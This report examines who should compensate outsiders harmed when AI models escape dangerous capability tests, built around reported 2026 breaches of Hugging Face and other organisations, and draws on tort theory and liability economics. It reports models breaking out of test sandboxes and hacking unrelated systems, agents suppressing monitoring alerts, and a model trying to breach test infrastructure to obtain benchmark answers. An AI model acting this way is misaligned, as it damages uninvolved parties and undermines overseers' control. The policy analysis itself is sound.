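# Who should pay when dangerous AI capability tests cause harm

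## Capability tests, the harm they did in 2026 and who has paid so far

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon. AI developers, specialist contractors and government institutes run these tests on new models. The model is supposed to stay inside a closed environment during the test, but in 2026 several models got out and got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

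A loss of that kind could fall on the company that developed the model, the contractor that ran the test, an insurer, the taxpayer or whoever was harmed. In this report, the tester is whoever runs the test, whether a developer, a contractor or a public institute. An outsider is a person or organisation harmed by a test it neither ran nor agreed to. A test escape is an event in which a model under test affects systems or people outside the intended test environment.

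### What the tests are for

A capability test measures what a model could do if somebody misused it or if it went wrong. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from whether a model has any tendency to do harm, which requires different experiments. It lists nine capabilities worth testing: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (whether a model can tell that it is being tested) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its local environment and acquiring the money and computers to run more AI systems). Cyber-offence matters most for the events of 2026. A cyber test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of problems in which the model has to find and exploit software weaknesses, scored by the share it solves.

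Developers put safeguards on the models they sell. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate programs that block inputs and outputs that look like an attack. Testers often switch these safeguards off, because a low score with them on may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards blocked it. Suppose a model solves 3 break-in problems out of 100 with its safeguards on and 60 without them. The lower score is mostly due to the safeguards, so the higher one is a better measure of what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way round them. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want testers to bring out a model's latent capabilities and to study it both with and without added filters. OpenAI (2026) says it left its product classifiers out of the test that went wrong in July for much the same reason, because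 it wanted to estimate the models' maximal cyber capabilities.

These tests deliberately weaken the model's refusals and remove the classifiers. That is not careless in itself, but the safety of outsiders then depends on the closed environment and the people watching it.

Shevlane and colleagues consider the developer's own staff irreplaceable as testers because they know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. They also want developers to give access to outside researchers and to independent auditors, who would judge whether a model is safe to train or release. Governments now test models too, through public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI cites the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain complex cyber operations over long periods.

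Developers want the results because a worrying one can lead them to delay or pause a training run, train a smaller model instead, hold back a release or add tighter controls to it. Governments want them because they fear very large harms. Shevlane and colleagues have in mind damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and without tests a regulator would have to guess which models could do it. Much of the value of testing is an external benefit, meaning that it goes to people other than whoever decides to run the test. A hospital or a bank, for example, can strengthen its defences earlier if somebody has found out what the next model can do. The damage from an escape is an external cost, because it falls on people other than whoever made that decision. The external benefit is a reason to consider answers other than making testers pay for everything,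 which would be fairly easy to defend if tests brought only the external cost.

OpenAI's leaders have a broader defence. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued in November that some risks only become visible once a system is used in real conditions, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Greg Brockman, its president, added that the most frightening course would be to keep systems away from the world until they were finished and then switch them on. This seems a reasonable case for releasing models in stages, but it does not apply very well to a sealed test. OpenAI had set up the July experiment to keep the models away from the outside world, and the organisations they reached had no say in whether to be exposed to them.

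Shevlane and colleagues had already warned that evaluations could themselves cause harm. Their real example was mild. While testing GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. But they also described an extreme case, in which a poorly managed test for self-proliferation leads to actual proliferation. They recommended that testers set up safety protocols where necessary, and that developers isolate risky models and tightly control their network access. They did not discuss who should pay if the protocols fail. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it will be awkward for those companies to call a model's escape during a test unforeseeable.

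AI agents, systems that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, can do damage in training, testing or ordinary use, and the arguments about who should pay differ between these settings. In training, a developer changes the model, for instance by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. A test measures the model as it stands. In ordinary use, customers or the developer's own employees put it to work. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions lawsuits by at least eight states over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. They had dealings with OpenAI, and nobody was testing the model for the public's benefit when the alleged harm occurred. The same report mentions agents at work inside OpenAI that were able to suppress monitoring alerts, which also happened in ordinary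 use and was not a test escape.

Officials do not always distinguish between testing a model and releasing it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release and was testing internally alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

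### The escapes of 2026

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber capabilities, with their refusals reduced. The models escaped containment, reached the open internet, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took solutions to the test from its database. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint later filed by California's attorney general and summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 16 July Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but it could not say whose system it was. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own.

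OpenAI found that, besides Hugging Face, its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more accounts during other evaluations. Willison (2026) quotes the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud computing company, who told Reuters that the agent had used a service that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone, and that Modal's own platform was intact. A longer technical report followed in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then conceded that it missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs before the breach.

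The total number of escapes at OpenAI is less clear. California alleges in its complaint that the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. This is one side's account, and Altman has rejected the state's general description of events. An agent can also escape control without touching anyone else's property, so the figure is not a count of victims. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The state's figure and OpenAI's statement could both be true if, for example, the incidents had one serious victim and a few others who lost little more than an afternoon to checking.

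Anthropic disclosed its own escapes on 30 July. Three of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, and malicious software from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The count of 15 systems is the closest we have to a measure of the damage, and estimating the cost would require the owners' bills for checking and cleaning them.

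*Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) recounts how a Meta model reached another company's systems after a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular was also testing a Google model. Public bodies were involved in the year's cases both as testers and as outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute ran tests with live internet access, and an escape in Australia involved the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government can therefore be a tester that may owe money or an outsider that has lost some, apart from anything it does about other people's losses.

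Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares the escapes to a leak from a chemical plant that drifts over a town whose residents have no contract with the plant. When a big cloud provider fails, its customers suffer, but they chose the provider and have a contract that deals with downtime. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about the risks of a benchmark. The comparison seems right, and the lack of a contract is what makes payment hard to settle in these cases.

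He overstates two points, though. He thinks these may be the first important cyber accidents to directly affect an organisation with no relationship to the company responsible. The Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that spread across the early internet and slowed or stopped thousands of machines, is arguably an earlier example. Hugging Face also did have a relationship with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after the breach that OpenAI had previously been a good partner (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). That relationship probably explains much of Hugging Face's response, and an outsider without one could not count on the same treatment.

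### What the losses consist of

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's statement puts a sum on the damage. The kinds of loss are clearer than the amounts.

Investigation and repair came first, and were probably the largest cost that Hugging Face itself had to bear. Its staff closed the weakness that had let the agents in, removed them from several clusters of machines, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials. They worked round the clock and brought in outside forensic specialists. They also had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked requests for help with this because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead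 of the usual days.

Not all of that spending is strictly a loss. Hugging Face added stricter controls on its clusters and a faster alarm system, and it is better protected now than it was in June. A court or an insurer would want to subtract the cost of such improvements. If, hypothetically, the company spent $3 million, including $1 million on defences it had lacked before, its loss would be nearer $2 million, although it would not have spent that $1 million that month without the break-in.

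Hugging Face first reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it was still assessing whether customer data was affected. It later reported access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. Xinhua also reported OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data, but OpenAI may well have meant its own customers, in which case the two statements don't conflict. Losses from exposed data are hard to estimate because there may be none for years and then large ones. Data exposed in a developer's test is presumably less dangerous than data held by criminals if the developer cooperates afterwards. But for several days Hugging Face did not know who had the data, so it had to act and spend money as if criminals did.

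Business interruption, the income a company loses while it cannot operate normally, seems to have been slight. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, verified that the software it distributes was clean, and apologised for "any disruption" without describing an outage. This is partly luck, because a test escape could also hit a platform that cannot keep running while its engineers work. Mogull recalls the CrowdStrike failure, in which one faulty update from a security company took down about 8.5 million systems and grounded airlines. An escape into a hospital's booking system could cost a great deal in cancelled appointments even if the repair cost little.

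The victim's own customers also bear losses. Hugging Face advised its users, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens (the digital keys their programs use to log in) and to check recent activity on their accounts, which takes each user a few minutes. To use made-up figures, if 100,000 users spent ten minutes each and their time was worth $60 an hour, the total loss would be $1 million. That could rival the victim's own repair bill, but each user would lose only $10, which nobody will go to court over.

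Public authorities bear the last kind of loss. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says that the FBI was alerted. Alabama issued a subpoena in August. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, and California opened an investigation in September. None of these offices said what its work would cost when announcing it. The cost would be hard to define, since the lawyers and agents draw their salaries anyway and the real loss is the other work they would have done. It also depends on how large the authorities think the incident is. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls it a "massive" data breach, which seems too strong for five customer datasets, though Alabama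 issued its subpoena before OpenAI had published its technical report.

### Who has paid

Hugging Face had to pay first, because it had detected the intrusion, stopped it and begun the forensic work before OpenAI contacted it.

Delangue then asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents had done, so that researchers anywhere could study them, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). He did not sue, and as of 27 July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. At the end of July, Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations" about the computing power.

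The $100 million in computing power that Delangue asked for looks more like a contribution to a public good, prompted by the accident, than an estimate of the damage. He tied the figure to what the community could build with it and gave no account of repair costs that would come close to that total. The cost to OpenAI would depend on where the computing power came from. Computing power that would otherwise stand idle costs its owner little more than the electricity, while computing power taken from paying customers or research costs the full price or more. The request may be sensible, but Hugging Face would still have to cover its own costs, and the four other services and the users who had spent time replacing their tokens would get nothing.

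OpenAI has both commercial and safety reasons to refuse the request for records. The Next Web points out that full records would show competitors how its systems behave without their safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues warn that the results of dangerous capability tests, and the techniques used to elicit those capabilities, can themselves help people who want to do harm. A complete log of a successful break-in is a clear example. As a compromise, OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to examine the models' behaviour and publish their findings. This gives the public much of what Delangue wanted to know, but not the means to check it.

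OpenAI has also helped Hugging Face in kind by working with it on the investigation, contributing to the written post-mortem and admitting it to a programme that gives defenders wider access to OpenAI's cyber tools. In response to the incident, OpenAI also hired outside advisers including CrowdStrike, accepted slower research while it tightened its controls and, by Altman's account in November, moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work for a time. These expenses and delays give OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but they are not compensation, because none of the money reaches anyone who suffered a loss.

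Hugging Face's reasons for not going to court are open to interpretation. Delangue insisted that the attack was a crime, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that he also said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Novak took him to be hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight the leading AI companies in court. Nvidia, the chip maker, bought Hugging Face in September, which would have made size less of an obstacle. Hugging Face had still taken no legal action when Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* was published after the sale, but so little time had passed that this is only weak evidence against Novak's reading. The simpler explanation is that a modest repair bill, uninsured or partly insured, was not worth a quarrel with an important partner. That would also explain why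 the request was for something other than money.

A non-profit group and the state of California have each sued over the breach, but neither asks the court to award damages to Hugging Face. Xinhua, the Associated Press and CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, all recounted the incident when they reported California's suit in mid-November. None of them mentioned a payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face, a settlement between the two or a final refusal. The companies may have settled privately, since such settlements are often confidential. As far as the public record showed in late 2026, Hugging Face had borne the loss itself, with some technical help from OpenAI, the company that caused it.

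### Fault, and two ways for the public to pay

Security researchers have disputed Delangue's description of the breach as the first cyberattack by autonomous agents. They blame human error, saying OpenAI apparently failed to configure a closed environment properly. According to The Next Web, how much is owed depends on which account is right. One company owes an apology if an engineer made a mistake, but a machine getting out on its own would be a new problem for the whole field and could justify a large fund.

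In law, the reverse is closer to the truth. Human error is the usual reason courts make people pay, and victims have a harder case when nobody could have contained the machine. The difference matters a great deal under some rules and not at all under others.

Under a negligence rule, a tester is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to show what a careful tester would have done, that this tester did not do it, and that this failure caused the harm.

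Under strict liability, a tester is liable for harm the test causes, no matter how careful the tester was. The victim still has to prove that the test caused the loss.

A no-fault compensation fund pays victims without proof that anyone was careless. The money can come from a levy on developers, from taxpayers, or both. Victims apply to the fund and don't have to sue the tester.

An outsider might face a $2 million repair bill after an escape. If the tester ignored clear warnings, it pays under strict liability, and also under negligence if the outsider can prove it ignored them. If the tester did everything a careful laboratory could, it still pays under strict liability, but under negligence the outsider bears the whole loss. A fund would pay in both situations, up to its limit, and who ultimately bears the cost depends on who financed the fund. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's admission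 that it missed warning signs makes a negligence claim look more promising than it did in July, although missing a sign doesn't necessarily mean failing to take reasonable care.

People who discuss these cases sometimes say that the public will end up paying, which can mean two things. It can mean that taxpayers share the loss through a fund, a state guarantee or the budget of a public institute whose own test went wrong. The cost is then spread over millions of people, and a legislature has at some point agreed to it. It can also mean that the victim, as a member of the public, bears the loss because nobody compensates them. This happens without a vote or an institution whenever a claim fails or is too small or too awkward to bring.

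If taxpayers don't pay to clean up after wealthy AI companies, a small software firm or a clinic may have to pay instead. Objecting to the use of public money is sound only if the tester pays when taxpayers don't. In the Hugging Face case, taxpayers have so far paid for the investigators and the state's lawyers, and Hugging Face has paid for the repairs.

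## Responsibility: who ought to pay as a matter of fairness

If nobody acts, the outsider harmed by a test escape bears the loss, as Hugging Face did. Shifting that loss to someone else requires a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm done to them, as one institution through which victims can shift their losses to others.

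By the autumn of 2026, many prominent people thought that AI companies should pay. The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* names Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, among those who agreed that the companies are liable. In October the White House ordered leading AI companies to disclose incidents of this kind and help the affected organisations repair the damage, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). But none of this explains why a company should pay for an accident in a test that the public had good reason to want.

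There are two main arguments about this. The imposed-risk argument makes the tester pay, and the shared-benefit argument makes the public pay part.

### The imposed-risk argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The tester chose to run a test that put outsiders at risk.
2. The outsiders did not consent to that risk.
3. They gained nothing from the test that everybody else did not gain too.
4. Whoever imposes such a risk on others owes them repair if it causes harm.
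5. So the tester should pay for the outsider's loss.

The premises about choice, consent and benefit apply well to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI chose to run the test and Hugging Face had no say in it.

A company that connects its computers to the internet may expect attacks, but that doesn't mean it accepts the risk of them. Similarly, a shopkeeper who buys a lock because burglars exist has not agreed to be burgled. A weak lock might be a reason to reduce what the shopkeeper can claim, but it doesn't amount to consent.

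The premise about owing repair needs the most support. The law professor George Fletcher defended a version of it in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). In his view, everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk. Victims can therefore claim compensation for harm from a non-reciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from any they impose in return. An aeroplane endangers the houses below it but they do not endanger it, so its owner owes the householder compensation for a crash even if the pilot flew carefully. Two aeroplanes in the same air endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other compensation for a collision unless somebody was negligent.

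Fletcher also discusses *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case that closely resembles a test escape. A landowner had a reservoir built, and the water broke through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay even though only his contractors had been careless. Fletcher thinks the surroundings explain the result. In textile country, full of mills, dams and reservoirs, the neighbours would have endangered each other in the same way, and strict liability would have made little sense.

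On this view, it matters who the outsider is. If two developers both run break-in tests and one's model gets into the other's servers, the argument for strict liability is fairly weak. A hospital doesn't expose developers to any comparable risk, and neither does Hugging Face. It hosts files that strangers upload, and one of these could conceivably infect a developer's machines, but that is an ordinary risk of sharing software that developers accept when they choose to download.

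Fletcher admitted that sorting risks into kinds is a matter of judgment. He wasn't sure whether a car and a bicycle impose the same kind of risk, or whether crop dusting becomes reciprocal once half the community does it. This could become a real problem for the argument if Mogull is right that every organisation that gives AI agents passwords and network access is building a small chemical plant of its own. Stray agents may then, in a few years, be a background risk that most firms impose on each other, much like ordinary driving. A dangerous capability test would probably still stand out, as racing does from ordinary driving, because the tester reduces a model's refusals and sets it to attack things.

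Shavell (2018), in *The Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to reserving strict liability for uncommon activities, because this exempts every common one, however dangerous. He worries that common dangerous activities then do too much harm, whereas Fletcher is concerned with equal security. Still, if Shavell is right, testers shouldn't face less liability just because many other firms have started running the same tests.

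Slavny makes a more basic criticism in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*. He finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. In a typical escape, avoidability also favours making the tester pay. Hugging Face could have closed the weakness that let the agents in, but it did not know that a test was under way. OpenAI knew about the test and controlled the environment, although, as Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, it took nearly a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The distribution of benefits is less clear, and the shared-benefit argument depends on it.

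Fletcher separates the victim's right to compensation from a particular defendant's duty to pay it. A defendant may have an excuse, such as compulsion or unavoidable ignorance, but the victim still has the right. In one of his examples, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young. The court did not make the company pay, because nobody could have anticipated the harm. A tester could perhaps make the same argument if a model being tested for its knowledge of chemistry somehow emptied a stranger's bank account, but could hardly make it if a model being tested for hacking ability broke into a stranger's computer.

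A victim can also have a right to compensation but nobody to claim it from. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. He imagines an untraceable agent that has its own money and has copied itself to a rented server. No one has documented such a system yet. If one escaped from a test, its victims would have as fair a claim as Hugging Face but no way to collect. Fletcher suggests that a social insurance scheme might give priority to people harmed by non-reciprocal risks, and these victims seem to be good candidates.

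### Why a justified test can still leave a debt

Even when a tester is right that a test was worth running, as it often will be, that doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. Suppose a test gives defenders an early warning worth $50 million and has a one in ten chance of an escape that costs a hospital $2 million. The expected loss is $200,000, so the test is clearly worth running. But the total costs and benefits are the same whether the tester, the taxpayer or the hospital pays the $2 million.

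The Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910) is the classic legal example. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm hit, with winds reaching 50 miles an hour and still rising. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up, replacing each rope as it wore through or snapped, and the waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that this was good seamanship and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. It made the shipowner pay anyway, because those in charge had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. The court added that if the crew had taken a valuable cable lying on the dock, nobody would doubt that the cable's owner could recover its value.

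Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, gives a similar but hypothetical case. A hiker caught in a blizzard finds a locked cabin, smashes a window, and spends three days eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Surely the hiker is justified but still owes the owner for the damage. Feinberg explains this with the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating a right, which means infringing it wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it, and the infringement is enough to create a debt.

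Some philosophers would say that the hiker does not infringe the owner's right, because a full statement of that right would include an exception for emergencies. Feinberg replies that the owner could then hope only for sympathy or charity, whereas almost everyone thinks the hiker owes compensation, as one owes repayment of a loan. This reply relies on a widely shared intuition, and those who reject it have to explain why the hiker should pay the owner anything.

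The hiker meant to break the window and the crew meant to hold the ship against the dock, but OpenAI did not decide to use Hugging Face's servers. The Minnesota court said that the ship's owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. An escape from a carefully run test looks more like that drifting ship. So *Vincent* and the cabin case show that people can owe compensation for damage they were justified in causing deliberately, but they don't show that people owe it for pure accidents.

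The imposed-risk argument depends here on Fletcher's reading of *Vincent* as a case about risk. On his reading, the ship endangered the dock in a way that the dock did not endanger the ship, whereas two ships tied to the same buoy would have owed each other nothing because the risk would have been mutual. This fits the court's remark about the drifting ship only if the storm counts as an excuse, which it may. A tester has no comparable excuse, because it chooses the day, the model and the tools, and can postpone the test if the containment isn't ready.

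Two judges dissented in *Vincent*. They thought that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk that a storm will trap one there. This argument doesn't apply to an outsider, who has no contract with the tester, but it might well apply to a cloud company that knowingly rented out the machines for the test.

In one legal tradition, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, the victim has no claim if a risk brings more benefit than cost. If a tram company knows that its trams occasionally jump the tracks, but preventing this would raise fares a lot, the people it injures bear their own losses. Fletcher asks why the passengers should prosper at the expense of the injured, and it is hard to see a good answer based on fairness. There may be one based on consequences, if making testers pay would stop valuable tests. Fletcher's alternative is for the law to protect individuals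 by "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities".

### The shared-benefit argument

The case for public money also starts from a claim about fairness:

1. Dangerous capability tests protect everyone, including people who never hear of them.
2. Those who benefit from a risky activity should share its costs.
3. The losses from escapes are among the costs of testing.
4. So the public should pay part of those losses.

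The principle of sharing costs has respectable support. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, argues that accident law should focus more on dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. The Minnesota court also mentioned a version of the principle, under which a government may take private property when public necessity requires it but must compensate the owner. If 100 million taxpayers split $1 million of a $2 million loss, each pays one cent, which seems little to pay for an early warning.

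The obvious objection to making the public pay as a beneficiary is that the developer benefits more than anyone and also created the danger. The best reply is that this developer isn't the only source of the danger. Kahn reports that Altman has warned of a coming "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open-source models, and a test on one company's model may show defenders what several other models will be able to do within months. This is a good reply for institutes and researchers who test models they didn't build, but only a partial one for developers. OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype in the July test, so much of the protection the public got from that test was against OpenAI's own work.

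The developer also profits from the model, so the principle that beneficiaries should pay can support charging the developer as easily as charging the taxpayer. A carmaker pays for its own crash tests, including any damage to the test centre, and treats this as part of the cost of selling cars. Porcaro wants strict liability partly to keep AI companies from "socializing their costs". Keating, in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, notes that courts give fairness as one of their main reasons for making a business pay for the harm that comes with its activities.

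Defenders of public funding can reply that profit from a model is not payment for the warning a test provides. A hospital that never buys anything from OpenAI may still be safer because of what a test found, and OpenAI can't charge it for that. This is true, but it only justifies having the public pay a share that reflects the benefit to non-customers. Customers can pay their share through prices. Fletcher discusses a similar arrangement for cars, in which motorists pay more so that manufacturers can compensate bystanders injured by defective cars. Splitting the loss this way seems fairer than covering all of it with taxes, since heavy users of a model would contribute more than people who never use it.

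Some firms run the same test for purely commercial reasons. A security company might measure how well a model breaks into systems because it wants to sell the model as a break-in service. Even the purpose of the July experiment is open to dispute. OpenAI describes it as an evaluation, but Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a congressional panel that the incident happened during a training run. If Mehta is right, the public would be paying for an accident in making a product.

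One could reply that the tester's motives don't matter as long as the public benefits. A lighthouse built to guide its owner's ships guides everyone else's as well. But the public gets very little from a result that stays in a company's files, so a public share could depend on the tester giving its findings to defenders or to a government institute. This condition would justify a public share for some commercial tests, but not for safety tests whose results nobody outside the company ever sees.

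People also argue that because everyone benefits from testing, the loss should stay with the victim, but a shared benefit is a reason to share the loss. Suppose a test costs a hospital $2 million and benefits 100 million people equally, counting the hospital as one of them. The hospital's fair share is two cents, and everyone else should pay the remaining $1,999,999.98.

The best argument against compensating people harmed by tests is that their gains and losses even out, which seems right when the losses are small. Everyone gains a little from many tests and occasionally loses a little from one, such as the ten minutes a user spends replacing an access token, and compensating such small losses would cost more than it is worth. But a clinic that loses half a year's income will not get it back through small gains from other people's tests.

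So under both the shared-benefit argument and the imposed-risk argument, an outsider who suffers a serious loss should be compensated for it. The arguments differ only over how much should come from the tester and how much from the taxpayer. The victim needn't wait for that to be settled, because the tester can pay first and then ask the public for a contribution.

### Four tests, four payers

Suppose again that an escape leaves a hospital with a $2 million bill, and that the tester had been careful.

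If a developer chose to test its own model, every premise of the imposed-risk argument holds and the developer should pay the $2 million. The shared-benefit argument is weakest here, for the reasons above. The developer might fairly ask for a modest public contribution if it shared useful findings, but the developer and, through its prices, its customers should still bear most of the loss.

When the law requires the test, the premise about choice changes, and Fletcher's excuse of compulsion becomes relevant. His example is a cab driver who leapt from his moving cab to escape a gunman. The court excused him, although the abandoned cab endangered a crowd of pedestrians. A developer under a legal duty to test has much more choice than that driver had, because it chose to build the model and usually chooses how to contain it. A driver who is legally required to have his brakes inspected is still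 responsible if he hits someone on the way to the garage. So a general duty to test before release should change the developer's responsibility little.

But if a regulator insisted on dangerous test conditions, such as live internet access and no classifiers, over the developer's objections, the state would have chosen much of the risk and should pay much of the $2 million. The state's share would depend on what the developer could still have done to prevent the escape.

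When a state institute runs the test, both arguments imply that the taxpayer should pay, because the state chose the risk on the public's behalf and for its benefit. Careful public testers can have trouble with containment too. Porcaro mentions a report by the UK AI Security Institute that one model tried to breach the institute's test infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible benchmark. The developer might owe the institute a contribution, because it created the danger and profits from the model. It would certainly owe one if it had concealed something that made an escape more likely.

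The two arguments can diverge if the hospital is abroad. British taxpayers may get most of the benefit from a British test, while a hospital in Brazil may get hardly any. This strengthens the hospital's claim, because Britain has imposed a risk on people who neither voted for the government that ran the test nor gained much from it.

The hardest case is a non-profit that tests someone else's model, as the Alignment Research Center did with GPT-4. The non-profit chose the risk, so the imposed-risk argument still applies to it. Good motives make no difference under Fletcher's principle, which concerns the risk, so a charity whose ambulance runs over a pedestrian owes him as much as a delivery company would. But the non-profit did not create the danger and doesn't profit from the model, which removes two of the best objections to sharing the cost.

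Who should share the $2 million depends on how the test came about. If the developer invited the test or provided access for it, the developer should pay most of the money, because it helped choose the risk and gets a safer product. If the non-profit downloaded an openly available model and tested it without asking anyone, the developer had a much smaller part in choosing the test. The case for public money is then probably stronger than for any other private test, provided that the non-profit publishes what it finds. The hospital should be paid either way, and it shouldn't have to work out which kind of test it was before claiming.

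## Incentives: fault-based and strict liability compared

The choice of who pays for an escape can also affect how often escapes happen. A tester has more reason to buy better containment, and perhaps to run fewer tests, if it expects to pay for an escape itself. Economists judge liability rules mainly by the incentives they create. They want people to take a precaution when it prevents more harm than it costs, and to do something risky only when the benefits exceed all the costs, including those of accidents that care doesn't prevent.

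### How much care is enough

Under a negligence rule, courts must decide what counts as reasonable care. The best-known formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. Hand thought the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

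Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so their value depends on how much expected harm they prevent. Suppose an escape from a particular test would cost outsiders $20 million. With basic containment, it has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected harm is $1 million. Extra containment costing $0.3 million would cut the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $0.2 million. Because it prevents $0.8 million of expected harm for $0.3 million, the extra containment is clearly worth buying, and a tester that goes without it is negligent.

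Due care requires much less than every possible precaution. Spending another $0.3 million to cut the chance of an escape from 1% to 0.5% would prevent only $0.1 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula would not require it. Even a careful tester would therefore have, on average, one escape in every hundred such tests.

Juries seldom do this arithmetic. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes California's standard instruction, which tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Courts also consider whether the defendant followed safety statutes and industry customs, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers assessing a model's capabilities ask it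 to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the containment and damages millions of machines. According to the paper, the company could well be liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions.

### Who can prevent an escape most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to put the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. A court can do so without finding that party at fault.

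In most test escapes, the cheapest cost avoider is on the testing side. Suppose 1,000 companies have a weakness the model could exploit, and each would have to spend $2,000 to fix it. Together they would spend $2 million, while the tester could contain the model for $300,000. One exception is Modal's customer, which could presumably have closed its open service at very little cost, and this would have kept out criminals too.

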